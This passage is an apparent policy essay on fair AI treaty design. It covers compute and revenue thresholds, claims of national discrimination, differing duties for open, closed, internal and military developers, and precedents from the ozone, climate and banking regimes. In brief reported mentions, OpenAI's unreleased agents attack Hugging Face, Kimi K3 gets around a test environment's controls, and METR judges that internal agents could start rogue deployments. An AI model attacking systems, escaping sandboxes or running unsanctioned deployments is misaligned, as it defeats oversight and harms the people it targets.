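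Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it includes the computing used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. Regulators can answer these questions, but their answers may differ, and a company close to the threshold has an incentive to choose the most convenient way of counting.

The strongest argument for placing duties on firms is that such duties can cover dangers that don't belong to any one model. A developer might let a spy steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one.

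They consider two objections. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities could spread to firms well below the threshold. They reply that the biggest developers would still need rules of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

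An international version would have another problem, which their paper doesn't discuss because it is about American law. A billion dollars buys more research in some countries than in others. If engineers earn less in China and a local government supplies cheap electricity and data centres, a Chinese developer could do the same work as an American one for well under $1 billion. American companies could then fairly complain that the rule favours their Chinese competitors, even though it names no country. A treaty could adjust for prices, but it would have to rely on governments to report their own subsidies honestly.

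Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, such as a law that applies to the whole firm once it has trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 is roughly this kind of hybrid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before the law passed, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Revenue and compute are measurable, but neither is a very close proxy for danger.

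### The charge that a neutral line targets one country

In 2019 France introduced a 3 per cent tax on the French revenue of certain digital businesses, mainly online marketplaces and targeted advertising. A company pays if it earns more than €750 million a year from these services worldwide and more than €25 million in France. The law names no company or country. The French government expected about 30 groups to pay. Most were American, and one, the advertising company Criteo, was French.

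The US Trade Representative investigated the French tax and concluded in December 2019 that it discriminated against American companies. The finding relied partly on statements by French ministers, who kept calling it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. The Trade Representative also argued that France had taxed services in which American companies lead but not others in which French companies do well, and that the worldwide threshold spared French firms that operate mostly at home. The United States threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on about $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne. It later announced smaller tariffs but never collected them.

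France replied that the tax applied to every company above the thresholds, including Chinese and European ones. The €750 million figure already determined which multinationals had to report their profits country by country under OECD rules. France could also justify its choice of services, since users create much of the value of a marketplace or a social network. These are decent reasons, but the nickname suggests ministers also had particular companies in mind.

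No neutral court has decided who was right. The American finding came from an American agency, and France's Constitutional Council was applying French law when it upheld the tax in 2025.

Americans have made similar complaints about the EU's Digital Markets Act. The act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a parent company that is worth at least €75 billion or has at least €7.5 billion in annual European turnover. The first seven companies the Commission designated were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, China's ByteDance and Booking, which operates from Amsterdam but has an American parent. While the law was in draft, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, Andreas Schwab, told the Financial Times that it should concentrate on the five biggest American companies, and that legislators should not add a European gatekeeper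 just to please President Biden.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. The Commission answered that its rules apply equally to all companies operating in the EU. That is true, but it would also be true of a rule drafted to catch only American companies. Better evidence for the European side is that ByteDance, a Chinese company, met the same criteria and lost its court challenge to its designation. Schwab's remark is awkward for the European side, although starting with the five biggest companies makes sense if they cause the biggest problems.

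A line that catches mostly one country's firms may therefore be fair. To decide whether a distinction is even-handed, WTO judges would look at who is just below the line and whether there is a good reason to leave them out. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold does fairly well on this test. When negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, it covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other American models but no European one, so an American company could reasonably have been suspicious. Within a year, Epoch AI's estimates put a model from France's Mistral above the threshold, so it had not permanently exempted European developers.

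If an AI treaty used a compute threshold, the United States might have more reason to complain than China. American developers usually reach each new level of compute first, so a threshold set just above the largest current training runs would cover only American companies for some months. The gap might last longer if American restrictions on chip exports lead Chinese developers to get more out of less compute. Which country feels singled out would depend largely on where negotiators set the threshold.

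### Six invented developers

Suppose governments agree on a test of dangerous abilities, and a score of 70 out of 100 means that a model could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Six developers have these figures:

| Developer | Home country | Largest training run (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | United States | 5 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $20 billion | 90 |
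| Birch | China | 6 × 10^25 | $600 million | $700 million | 80 |
| Cedar | Canada | 3 × 10^24 | $20 million | $40 million | 72 |
| Dogwood | United States | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $3 billion | 85 |
| Elm | Japan | 2 × 10^26 | $9 billion | $1.5 billion | 50 |
| Fir | Germany | 2 × 10^25 | $100 billion | $300 million | 35 |

Birch has found more efficient training methods. Cedar used distillation, that is, it trained a small model on the outputs of Alder's stronger one. Dogwood is a start-up with rich investors and few customers. Elm used a lot of compute on a mediocre model. Fir is a carmaker with a modest model for its own use.

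| Trigger | Covered | Dangerous but not covered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Alder, Birch, Dogwood, Elm, Fir | Cedar |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue (California's heavier duties) | Alder, Elm | Birch, Cedar, Dogwood |
| More than 10^26 FLOP and a score of at least 70 (ICT4Peace, lower end) | Alder, Dogwood | Birch, Cedar |
| More than $1 billion in AI research spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Alder, Dogwood, Elm | Birch, Cedar |
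| A score of at least 70 | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | None |

The ICT4Peace test covers no harmless developers, but both developers it covers are American, and it misses a Chinese model nearly as dangerous as Dogwood's. At 10^27 FLOP, the upper end of its range, the test would cover nobody. California's revenue threshold is meant to protect small companies, but it also exempts Dogwood from the heavier duties, leaving it with only the basic ones.

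The danger score looks perfect only because the example defines danger by the score. In practice, someone has to test Cedar's model before anyone knows that it scores 72, so the score can't be used to decide who has to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brought new duties. It would make more sense to use a low compute threshold to decide who must test, and the test results to decide who has further duties. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Elm and Fir would pay for one round of tests and have no further duties. Birch would have the same duties as Alder and Dogwood.

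This would work less well over time. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. A newcomer could match Dogwood's current model with about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, which is below the ICT4Peace range. After three years it would need only about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP and would fall below the European threshold too. Dogwood would probably use the savings to train a stronger model and stay covered, so the followers would be the ones to escape. Lowering the threshold every year would catch them, along with a growing number of harmless models.

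Cedar escapes every trigger except the danger score. A law could cover Cedar by counting the compute that went into the original model as well as the copy, which would put Cedar above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. If Cedar spent $4 million, the bill would not have covered it. Regulators would also have trouble proving where Cedar's training data came from, especially if Cedar bought it from someone else. It may be more practical to make Alder responsible for detecting customers who harvest its model's outputs on a large scale, since every trigger in the table already covers Alder.

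## Identical duties that weigh differently on open, closed and government developers

A treaty that covers the right developers and gives them all the same duties can still burden some far more than others, because they work in different ways. A closed commercial developer, such as OpenAI, keeps its models' weights on its own servers and sells access. An open-weight developer, such as Moonshot in Beijing, publishes the weights. Some developers keep their strongest model for their own staff, and a military or intelligence laboratory keeps its work secret from nearly everyone. One company can belong to several of these groups.

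Here is roughly how five common duties would affect each group:

| Duty | Closed commercial | Open-weight | Internal use only | Military or intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Delays sales | Must allow for whatever strangers could turn the model into | No release, so no test | No public release, so no test |
| Report incidents | Can search its own logs | Can't see how people use their copies | Sees everything, but outsiders see nothing | A report might reveal a secret capability |
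| Withdraw a dangerous model | Switches it off | Can't recall the copies | Has nothing on the market to withdraw | May have to give up a weapon or a defence |
| Admit outside evaluators | Has to grant access | Evaluators can download the model without asking | Has to reveal a model that rivals may not know about | Could admit only people with security clearance |
| Protect the weights | Expensive | Pointless after publication | Most valuable, since a thief would get the strongest model | Already normal practice |

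### Recalling a model that anyone can copy

Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives a government figure of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open models, though this surely includes many repeats.

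Since August 2026, *Article 93* of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A closed developer can comply by switching the model off. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that American export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer. The shutdown must have been expensive, but Anthropic was able to carry it out. Moonshot could close its download page and stop running Kimi K3 for customers, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers.

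China could call a withdrawal duty discriminatory in effect, since so many of the developers that can't comply are Chinese. The best reply is that publishing weights is irreversible, which is a relevant difference whatever the developer's nationality. If a dangerous ability comes to light after release, only a closed developer can limit the harm. But this is a reason for extra care before publication. A duty that nobody can perform afterwards makes no one safer, and in practice it would be a hidden ban on publishing weights. Governments that want such a ban should enact it openly and say which models it covers.

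They would then have to defend its drawbacks. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading closed developers, have warned officials in Washington about powerful open-weight models. Their warnings may be right, but the companies also have a commercial interest in making them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

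Chinese developers may also come to bear less of the burden. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba released the latest model in its flagship Qwen series without the weights. In October China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and the draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If China adopts it, Chinese law may limit some of the same releases that a treaty would.

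EU law gives open-source developers of frontier models little relief. A developer that publishes its model under a free licence is exempt from some paperwork, including technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, according to a table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, according to the text of Article 53 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so it presumably does not cover Kimi K3.

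Incident reporting is awkward for open-weight developers too. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If the hackers ran their own copy, DeepSeek had no logs to check and probably learned of the attacks when everyone else did. A duty to report only known incidents would be fair to DeepSeek but would produce few reports.

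California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a neutrally worded clause that gives open-weight developers a lighter duty than closed ones. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. A developer therefore has to report an injury that results when a criminal steals its closed model. The clause doesn't apply when a criminal downloads an open model and causes the same injury, because the developer authorised everyone to have the weights.

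The duty to protect weights raises the same problem, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models handles it sensibly. A company that signs the code must secure a model's weights until it publishes or deletes them. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so each strong open release reduces what closed rivals have to protect.

### Models that never leave the company

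Governments agree more on testing than on almost anything else in AI safety, but they usually mean testing before a model's public release. GCSP describes rules or plans of this kind in China, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, where an executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. Testing requirements triggered by release do not apply to a company that never releases its model.

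At least two American companies have such models. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* on the blog thezvi (2026).

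By November the gap had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by strangers but do much less about theft or loss of control, which weakens the case for a lighter duty on internal models. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

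Internal models can be more dangerous than released ones in some ways. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models change the company's code or launch training runs. An internal model can also change every week as engineers retrain it and connect it to new tools, so a regulator who waits for it to go from experiment to everyday use may never find a single moment when that happens.

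The California and New York laws cover internal use, but weakly. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish reports on a new model until it leaves the company. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state confidential summaries every quarter. Kwon and Casper found that neither law defines "extensively" and that officials cannot check the summaries. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be weaker still. It would penalise developers that deploy a model without taking part in government evaluations, but it defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody.

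It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market, which suggests a release. But one recital says that a model also counts as on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, considers this the more persuasive of two arguments for including internal models. An exemption for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). However, the Act excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market, and a company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that helps its engineers build the next one.

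A treaty that copied the usual release trigger would therefore favour American laboratories. If it also required developers to withdraw dangerous models, China would have good grounds to complain that Moonshot had an obligation it couldn't meet, while Anthropic had none for Model 2. Chinese companies presumably use unreleased models too, but a company that soon publishes most of what it trains benefits less from this gap in coverage.

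Outside evaluators can close some of this gap. From February to March 2026, the research group METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to shut down. On average, the internal models were about two months ahead of public ones.

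Participation was voluntary. Any company could have dropped out without METR disclosing it, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. A legal duty would strengthen evaluators' position. Under *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, EU officials can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code.

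Giving evaluators access is the one duty that is clearly easier for open-weight developers. In August, Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Standard reports, and by then the institute could have downloaded the model without Moonshot's help. But evaluators can't learn from the weights how a company monitors its own use of AI. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, which China has not done.

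### Military and intelligence laboratories

The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. *Recital 24*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two main reasons for the military part of the exclusion: EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law already governs military activity. Neither reason could justify the same exclusion in an AI treaty, because the treaty would itself be international law and the states signing it would have authority over their own security.

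Governments that develop AI would probably demand an exclusion for their own models, because tests and incident reports could show a rival what those models can do. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into military sites, but the governments concerned had already agreed to destroy the weapons there, whereas nobody is proposing that armies give up AI.

A military exclusion is hard to define. A Verfassungsblog article on the exclusion in the EU's AI Act warns that national security is difficult to separate from ordinary public security, which the Act does cover. A border agency that uses one model to look for both spies and smugglers might or might not be exempt. Armed forces also buy models from commercial developers. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according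 to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). If the treaty excluded only systems that are exclusively military, OpenAI's commercial models would still need testing, but a version it trained only for the Pentagon would not. A government could then exempt its most dangerous project by moving it into a defence laboratory.

A military laboratory would have the least trouble protecting its model weights, since guarding secrets is part of its work. IFP, an American think tank, wants defence and intelligence agencies to help write security guidelines for model weights and test those guidelines in a government facility.

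### Equal outcomes or equal procedures

One way to deal with these differences is to require the same level of safety from everyone and let each developer reach it by its own means. The argument for equal outcomes goes roughly like this:

1. The purpose of a safety duty is to prevent harm.
2. Developers have different ways of preventing it. OpenAI can block a suspicious customer, while Moonshot can remove dangerous material from its training data before it publishes a model.
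3. If everyone has to follow one procedure, it will suit some developers and be useless or impossible for others.
4. So the treaty should set the level of safety and leave the method open.

This resembles the revised American shrimp rules, which accepted different programmes if they protected turtles comparably well. California's SB 53 also leaves the method open. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Unlike the shrimp rules, however, SB 53 doesn't set a common level of safety that every developer must reach.

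The strongest objection to requiring equal outcomes is that nobody can measure safety well enough to tell whether two methods are equally good. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material from its training data, yet its model came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a key test of cyber ability. A regulator that had accepted filtering as Moonshot's way of meeting the duty would have got much less protection than expected. A test of the outcome did reveal this, and a rule that merely required filtering would have let the model through. But a benchmark covers only some of what a hacker might do, and a developer that knows which benchmark counts can prepare for it.

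Requiring the same outcome from every developer can also burden some more than others. Anthropic can make a model that is very good at hacking and control who uses it. Moonshot, which releases its models' weights, would have to make a weaker model or keep the weights private.

Equal procedures are much easier to check. An inspector can confirm that a company ran a certain test on a certain date, and has little room to accept a poor substitute from a friendly country. This matters a lot when states distrust each other. But drafters tend to describe what their own country's companies already do. A duty to monitor customers and cut off dangerous ones would cost OpenAI almost nothing, but Moonshot couldn't carry it out for copies of its models that it doesn't host. If Chinese drafters instead required every developer to publish its weights for inspection, Moonshot could comply easily, but Anthropic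 would lose its business.

The two approaches suit different parts of a duty. Measurement should follow the same procedure everywhere, because results are otherwise hard to compare. There is less reason to standardise safeguards if evaluators then test them by trying to break them.

### One testing duty for all four developers

"Every developer must test its models before release" misses two of the four developers. A version that reaches them all might read:

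> Every developer, public or private, must have an independent evaluator test a model for dangerous capabilities before it (a) uses the model for any work other than testing, (b) gives outsiders access to it, or (c) publishes its weights. The evaluator must assume that an attacker has all the access the step would provide. If the model exceeds the agreed limits, the developer may not take the step until its safeguards have withstood the evaluator's attempts to defeat them. The developer must repeat the test every three months while it uses the model or provides access to it.

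For a closed developer, little would change except that the first test would come earlier. The evaluator would attack the model as a dishonest customer might, and the developer could restrict access if a later test went badly.

Moonshot would face a harder test before publication than OpenAI. The evaluator would have the weights and could retrain the model to remove its refusals or restore abilities that Moonshot had filtered out. Moonshot could not recall the weights once they were published, so the limits would have to leave a margin for methods that attackers discover later. An American company that published its weights would bear the same burden. If a model failed, Moonshot could still withhold the weights, as Alibaba did.

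The draft covers Model 2 because coding and generating data are both work. It also avoids defining "extensive" use. The repeated tests follow METR's practice. In a progress report, METR (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model when it goes public. The main drawback is that laboratories train many exploratory versions, and fully testing each one would slow research considerably. The treaty could let a test of the strongest version cover weaker ones that a developer uses in the same way, provided the evaluator agrees on which is strongest.

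A military laboratory could use a security-cleared evaluator from outside its chain of command. The evaluator would tell the treaty's officials when the test took place and whether the model stayed within the limits, but not what the model can do. Other governments would have to take this largely on trust, and China and the United States would have little reason to believe each other's certificates. IFP recommends that the US government and industry prototype verification technology together, including a fully verifiable data centre. Until such technology works in a classified facility, the duty would legally bind military laboratories, but compliance would be much harder to verify there than at a company.

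## Longer deadlines, aid and access for those who start behind

A government with no evaluators of its own would struggle to enforce even a well-drafted testing duty. A treaty can impose the same duty on every state but give some states more time to comply, or pay part of their costs. Diplomats usually justify this by the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which the 1992 climate treaty adopted. Under this principle, every state must help to solve a shared problem, but those that did more to cause it, or are better able to solve it, should do more and start sooner.

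### The ozone timetable

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Article 5 gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if it consumed less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled chemicals per person and stayed below that level during the delay. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with more destructive chemicals counting for more.

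This ceiling was generous. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have consumed some 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the CFC consumption of the United States in 1986. It never came close. But both groups of countries had to give up CFCs in the end, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers:

| Step | Industrial countries | Qualifying developing countries |
|---|---|---|
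| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005 |
| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

Negotiators originally chose 2000 as the end date for industrial countries, which put the developing countries' date at 2010. They later moved the industrial countries' date to 1996 but kept 2010 for developing countries, so the delay grew from ten years to fourteen.

States can give up the favoured status of developing country, as Cyprus and Malta did around the time they joined the European Union. Few others have wanted to. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates still have the status, although they are much richer than Ukraine, which does not have it.

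China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol on its 1987 terms because they expected to pay heavily to replace chemicals that rich countries had used for decades. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which industrial countries finance and which pays "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $1 million replacing worn-out equipment anyway, the fund can pay the other $2 million. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

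Developing countries hold half the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund, and decisions need a majority of both these countries and the donors, so donors cannot decide alone. If the promised money or technology fails to arrive, a developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot comply, and they may not start proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do. By 2009 the protocol had become the first UN treaty joined by every member of the United Nations.

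### How far studies credit the delay and the fund

Industrial countries made most of the early cuts, and the Montreal Protocol may not have caused all of them. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that before the protocol's limits took effect, many countries had already cut their CFC emissions by more than it required. On this view, the treaty largely formalized cuts that rich states were willing to make anyway. We can learn little from this about China and India, where demand for refrigerators was still growing.

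Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) credits a combination of aid, which made membership attractive to developing countries, and limits on trade with non-parties, which made staying out expensive. The two began within about a year of each other, so we cannot tell from the dates when states joined which mattered more. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman (1996) judged the fund a partial success.

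The best evidence for the fund is that China and India had demanded money and joined soon after they were promised it. The delay probably also helped, because by the time developing countries had to stop using CFCs, industrial countries had already paid to develop and test the substitutes.

Neither provision guaranteed compliance. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC to eastern China. The rise came years after the 2010 deadline, and emissions fell after the discovery.

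### Self-chosen climate targets and late bank deadlines

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 lets each state set its own target. A state must submit a new target every five years and report on its progress, but missing the target breaks no rule. In the last hours of the negotiations, American officials noticed that the text used "shall" in requiring rich countries to adopt economy-wide emission targets. They insisted on "should", because the Obama administration could not have got a binding target through the Senate.

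Almost every state joined the Paris Agreement, including China and India, which had no emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol. But the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C even if every state met its target, above the agreement's goal of well below 2°C. Rich countries had also promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but did not reach that sum until 2022.

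An AI version of nationally set climate targets would let each government choose the level of danger at which it stops a model, much as companies chose their own thresholds at Seoul. One country's large emissions cut can make up for another's small one, but if a model could escape control, a cautious threshold in Canada would do little to make up for a reckless one elsewhere.

Bank regulators instead gave some banks a fixed delay. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board required global systemic banks to have enough capital and special debt to absorb the losses if they failed, equal to at least 16 per cent of risk-weighted assets by 2019 and 18 per cent by 2022. Banks based in emerging economies had until 2025 to reach the first level and 2028 to reach the second. Only four banks qualified for the delay, all of them Chinese, and one was the largest bank in the world by assets.

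There was a decent reason for the delay, although the size of these banks makes it look like a favour to China. Emerging economies had smaller bond markets, so their banks would have had trouble finding buyers for so much special debt. The rule would also bring the deadlines forward if a country's corporate bond market grew beyond 55 per cent of its annual output within five years.

Banking is a closer match for AI than ozone is, because a single failure can do enormous damage. Regulators gave Chinese banks extra years only to build the cushion that makes a failed bank easier to wind up, not to meet the capital requirement that makes a bank less likely to fail.

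### Paying for safety duties with access

States with no frontier developer would need little help with the costs of an AI treaty and are more likely to ask for the technology. Stauffacher argues that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the countries with the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder" behind them. His paper for ICT4Peace therefore combines safety duties and access in one bargain, as the NPT did with peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries think the nuclear powers delivered too little of what they promised, so he wants the AI version to be funded and to start early.

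Stauffacher suggests three ways to widen access to AI. Countries could adapt open models to their own languages, laws, farms and hospitals, which costs far less than training a frontier model. Neighbours could share a computing centre, as European physicists share CERN. Development banks could pay to build and maintain open models as public goods, like Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published its training data and methods as well as its weights. Expertise matters as much as equipment, because donated hardware is useless without electricity and engineers. He also wants donors to train officials to evaluate models and respond to incidents, and to pay for developing countries to take part in negotiations.

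The fear of exclusion has some basis. An explainer in The Indian Express warns that countries could use legitimate safety concerns as a pretext for denying technology to others, as it says they have done with environmental and child labour standards in trade. Its example is the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

The ozone precedent is partly misleading because the Multilateral Fund paid for substitutes for the dangerous product, so more aid meant less danger, whereas aid for AI access provides the product itself. Adapting a model that anyone can already download adds little risk. But a regional computing centre large enough to train frontier models could create another frontier developer, and safety duties would have to apply to it from the first day.

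### WAICO and the trusted partners

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) offers access to almost anyone. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference there that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

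The 37 signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and South Africa, but not India or any member of the G7 or the EU, according to the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Later counts are higher. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 38 signatories, and in October Pakistan's foreign minister spoke of about 50 members, according to the Syrian news agency SANA. The minister may have included states that had agreed to join but had not yet signed.

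WAICO says that any state can join. China has invited the European Commission, the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo reports, and its ambassador in Washington has urged the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The OECD's Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 members, is supposed to be open too, but a former G20 negotiator complains in Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* that countries must endorse the OECD's AI principles to get in, even if they had no say in writing them.

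The promises are fairly modest. President Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, along with centres to help regional groups such as the African Union apply AI, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. That is about eight places a year for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists common technical standards and support for open-source AI among the organisation's main functions.

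So far WAICO has mainly produced signatures and meetings. Its founding agreement took effect on 26 November, Klerk.ru reports. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the researcher Veronika Blablová says WAICO mostly brings together work that China was already doing with individual countries. She also thinks China may look like the steadier partner because American policy on access has changed so often.

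The G7's debate about access began with one of those changes. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical infrastructure, Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports. Amazon had reportedly told the White House that users could get around some of the models' safeguards. But Americans could get around them too, so this does not explain why only foreigners had to lose access. (The US government could reply that it can prosecute Americans more easily.)

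At their summit a few days later, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. French president Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks and warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. The summit ended without an agreement on access. Anthropic and Google DeepMind's broader plan for an American-led coalition to set AI rules also produced nothing binding, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

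For a hospital that needs to find the holes in its software before a hacker does, the G7 idea is more valuable than WAICO's training places. It is also much easier to call discriminatory, because the United States would decide whom to trust and the leaders agreed on no criteria. It would help to publish requirements for how a partner must protect its access, and to promise not to cut anyone off without notice and reasons, except in an emergency.

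Nobody has yet tried the bargain that ICT4Peace proposes. WAICO does not ask its members to test models in return for access, and the G7 leaders did not reach agreement on terms.

### Which AI duties can wait

CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage depends on the total the world has released. The freeze for developing countries, which took effect in 1999, held China and India to a combined 65,000 tonnes or so a year. Ten years at that rate is less than eight months of the world's consumption in 1986. This was a small addition to the total in return for including the two most populous countries.

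The danger from a frontier model doesn't depend on its developer's share of the world's AI. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents from a single company, according to the political scientist Robert Trager (2026) in Foreign Affairs. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with an untested frontier model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that testing would have prevented. If three such developers could delay testing for ten years, they would run that risk 30 times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent.

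Most states that start behind have no frontier developer today, so delaying their obligations endangers nobody. But a ten-year exemption would give developers a good reason to move to those states. The delay should therefore end automatically once any developer in the country trains a model above the treaty's threshold, just as the bank rule tied its deadlines to the bond market.

An automatic end would also settle who counts as a late starter. China benefited as a developing country under the ozone treaty and as an emerging economy under the bank rule. But its best AI models are only months behind American ones, so it could not reasonably claim extra time to test them.

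Some duties can wait much more safely than others:

| Duty | Extra time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test a potentially dangerous model before using it | None | One missed test may be enough |
| Protect the model's weights | None | A thief has to succeed only once |
| Warn other states about a serious incident | None | They need the warning while they can still act |
| File reports in a standard format | Two or three years | A rough report still contains most of the useful information |
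| Have an outside audit every year | Several years, for developers below the threshold | Auditors are scarce, and a later audit can catch most of what an earlier one would have found |
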